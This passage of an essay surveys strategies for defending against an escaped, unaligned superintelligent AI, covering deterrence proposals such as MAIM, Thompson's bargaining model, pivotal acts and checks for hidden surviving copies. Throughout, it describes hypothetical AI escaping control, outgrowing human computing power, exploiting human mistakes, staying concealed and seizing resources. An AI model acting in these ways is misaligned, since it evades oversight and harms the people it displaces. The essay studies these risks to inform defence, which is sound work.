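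Even trustworthy AI might not be enough. In a discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that defers to its users will carry out those mistakes, while an unaligned AI exploits them. People might also be unable to copy a strategy that is too complicated or subtle for them to understand. Christiano added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

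Some moves are also useful only to the rival. An AI that needs no food or air could release a deadly virus without harming itself, but people would gain nothing by doing the same.

People's initial lead in resources may not last if the rival's resources grow faster. If the rival starts with 1% of the world's computing power and doubles it every month, while everyone else takes a year to double theirs, the rival overtakes the rest of the world in just over seven months. To keep their lead, people would have to stop the rival from growing much faster than they do, by protecting their computers from theft and refusing to sell the rival more computers. This requires cooperation from most of the companies that own large numbers of chips.

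### North Korea and the superintelligence

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and that the damage an agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and a leader whose goals conflict with most other people's. The country might rule the world if it were transported 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated.

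Barak suggests measuring intelligence, very roughly, by computing power. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. People keep order today by spending much more on defence and policing than criminals and hostile states spend on attacks. More intelligence makes both sides more effective, so defenders with a large enough lead should still be able to keep order. He also thinks very large attacks may be disproportionately difficult, since killing 1,000 people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

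One reader replied that superintelligent AI might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, including many lethal inventions, and defenders would have to counter each one in time. If there were 20 lethal inventions and defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would have only a 36% chance of stopping them all. As an example of a threat too hard for its time, the reader gave an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have been possible in principle, but nobody alive then could have done it.

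Barak answered that he wasn't promising safety. His claim is about unaligned AI that is completely outmatched, as North Korea is by the United States, rather than a near-equal such as Russia. This makes the claim more plausible but less useful to the defender. Barak says that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them, and the defender may face that situation. Having several superintelligences would not help if they were all misaligned for the same reason, as copies of one model would be.

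Even a partly successful defence would help protect against other threats. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they could also stop an obedient one controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. The defender could help by trying to find weaknesses in important software before the rival did. Hospitals and power companies would still need time to install the fixes.

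### Threatening the builders

Deterrence may work better on the people who build superintelligences than on a superintelligence itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, each major state would threaten to sabotage any project close to producing a superintelligence, so that nobody would attempt to build one. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks or saboteurs and end, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres.

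Hendrycks and his co-authors think a crude form of this deterrence will exist by default, because the largest training runs need huge facilities that are hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, inspecting each other's data centres, and building their own far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi considers the idea worth preparing but doubts that it is the default. For deterrence to work, every government would have to believe that its competitors took superintelligence seriously and would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. There is little historical basis for such confidence, since North Korea and others built nuclear weapons after correctly guessing that nobody would go far enough to stop them. A superintelligence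 is also harder to recognise than a bomb, and a government might prefer not to notice one. If the threat to attack was real but nobody believed it, it could lead to war without deterring anyone.

Zvi also questions what sabotage would achieve, because developers keep backups and even a successful attack might delay them by only a few months. That could be enough for the defender. In the 24-month example, a two-month delay would let the defender succeed where they would otherwise miss a five-month deadline. But the sabotage would have to hit the right project, and it might make that project's government less willing to help with the rest of the plan.

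None of this deters a rival that has already escaped. The state that built it can no longer call it back, and threatening to bomb a data centre it has left may not influence it.

### What the rival might accept

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about dealing with the rival directly. His 2026 paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that doesn't care about people and wants resources they own, such as zinc. He asks when the AI would be better off leaving people alive and productive.

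People are in the best position when they can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity and computing power. The threat is credible only if the theft would harm people more than carrying out the punishment would. The AI then expects to be punished for stealing, so it chooses to trade. Kill switches could provide this kind of leverage, which *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* discusses for a network of escaped agents. But people who can still punish the AI may also be able to switch it off, so the bargain is most useful when switching it off would do people a lot of harm.

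If no government can punish the AI, competition might restrain it. Suppose there are several equally strong AIs and people can move between their territories. An AI that takes everything from its workers would lose them to a competitor, so it has a reason to take less. This fails if people can't leave or if the AIs agree not to compete.

A single AI with no competitors might restrain itself if it has a long-term stake in what people produce. It can take everything now, which gives it a large payoff *S* this year and a small one, *s*, in every later year because people have lost the means or the will to work. Or it can take a moderate amount *T* every year, like a tax. If it values a payoff next year at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now, it prefers the tax when

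*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, *δ* must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a condition because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against a proposal from safety research to make AIs care only about the short term so that they are less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to spare its victims.

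The rival's patience also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be stopped. Suppose it values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's but sees a 25% chance that the defender will stop it before then. Its effective *δ* is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, which is below the 0.78 it needs to prefer the tax. Trying to destroy the rival could therefore make it more destructive, and the defender can't easily bargain with the rival while preparing an attack the rival might notice.

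In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people. People could respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it would have to pay in advance for anything more. This works if the AI is willing to wait for delivery, and if billions of people, many of them poor or frightened, all refuse to produce a surplus.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient. But the later cases also depend on people remaining useful. If the AI could replace them with machines and earn 40 a year after taking everything, instead of 10, it would hold back only if *δ* were at least 70/60. Since *δ* must be below 1, even the most patient AI would take everything.

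Thompson's partial answer is that the AI might leave simple jobs to people even if it could do every job better, because its own time is more valuable elsewhere. That is a good reason to trade with people who already exist, but people also use land, energy and water, which the AI may be able to use more profitably. His model also leaves out the possibility that people will build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. To prevent that, the first might get rid of people even if trading with them were profitable.

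A successful bargain might keep people alive without stopping the rival, which could then rule them permanently and demand tribute. A temporary deal could be more valuable if it gave the defender a few more months to prepare, but the rival would also grow during those months.

### One decisive act

A defender who removes one rival may soon face another, so some people favour a pivotal act, which would end the danger for a long time. The usual example, which nobody means as a real plan, is to melt all the world's graphics processors so that nobody can train another AI. In the version associated with MIRI, developers build an AI just capable enough to carry out one such act, whereas here a sped-up person would do it.

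Supporters of a single decisive act think nothing else may be fast enough. If takeoff lasts weeks and one project is far ahead, a treaty would come too late, and each government that joined would give the rival another chance to learn of the plan or block it. Removing rivals one at a time would also eventually fail if new ones kept appearing.

Critics, including Christiano, object that planning such an act makes the world more dangerous. A government that discovered a secret plan to disable its computers might attack first or hurry to finish its own superintelligence. The planners would also be relying on beliefs that nobody can test beforehand about how fast takeoff will be, whether the rival is dangerous and whether the act will work.

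A simple calculation of expected lives can justify terrible actions on weak evidence. Suppose an act would kill 100 million people but would certainly stop the rival, which might otherwise kill all eight billion. The act saves more lives in expectation whenever the chance of extinction is above 1.25%. A thoughtful person could wrongly convince themself of that during a long period of isolation. The danger grows if several groups follow the same rule. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the act is necessary, there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead.

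Some proposals try to keep the speed while reducing the danger. The planners could choose an act that would do no harm if their beliefs were false. They could promise to break the law only when absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, and then only as far as needed. They could also promise that nobody would regret supporting them or staying out of their way. If the project is secret, such promises do little to reassure people, because the people they are meant for have not heard them.

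Governments could remove part of the conflict by approving an emergency plan in advance. They might agree on the evidence that would trigger it, the data centres it would close and the officials who could cancel it. The defender could then act within hours, with permission, and other countries would know what was happening. This is much easier to justify than acting in secret. But the plan takes months or years to prepare, and in a fast takeoff the defender may not have time to get permission.

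### After the rival is gone

The defender would first have to check that no copy of the agent was still running. Suppose there is an even chance that one copy survived, and that a surviving copy has a 30% chance of revealing itself each month. After six months with no sign of it, the chance that a copy is still running falls to about 10%. But a superintelligence that knew how to wait might never reveal itself, in which case six months without a sign of it would not lower the estimate at all. Companies would also have to check their backups before restoring them, because an old backup could contain a copy of the agent.

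After the defender stopped one rival, somebody else could build another. The first rival's developers would still know how they had built it, and others might work it out once they knew it was possible. If the defender had a 90% chance of stopping each new rival, the chance of stopping seven in a row would be slightly less than half. In Byrnes's scenario, where thousands of small groups could build a superintelligence with ordinary hardware, seven rivals might appear quickly.

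A narrow escape might persuade governments to agree to the halt they had refused before. It might have less effect than a disaster, though, because a rival stopped in time would leave little visible damage. Sceptics could say it had never been dangerous, so the defender would have to keep good evidence. A contained copy of the rival would be the most convincing evidence, and could help researchers learn how it became misaligned. But the copy could also escape, or a government might be tempted to use it.

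Turchin's proposal for a permanent human guard avoids having to start again with each new rival. But someone enhanced for an emergency would then keep extraordinary powers indefinitely, and their values would have more time to change. Barnett and Scher list four sources of catastrophic risk from AI: loss of control, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, and irreversible authoritarian rule. A defender who stopped the rival would have dealt with one case of lost control, but could cause irreversible authoritarian rule by staying in charge.

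The defender's powers should therefore end on conditions set before the mission. Their access to private networks could expire after a fixed period, and the hardware could return them to normal speed unless several independent groups agreed to an extension. They would also need legal protection for authorised actions, so that fear of prosecution did not give them a reason to keep their powers. Deleting them after the mission would be cruel, and would leave nobody with experience to face the next rival. If they agreed to be paused instead, somebody would have to guard the computer that could restart them.
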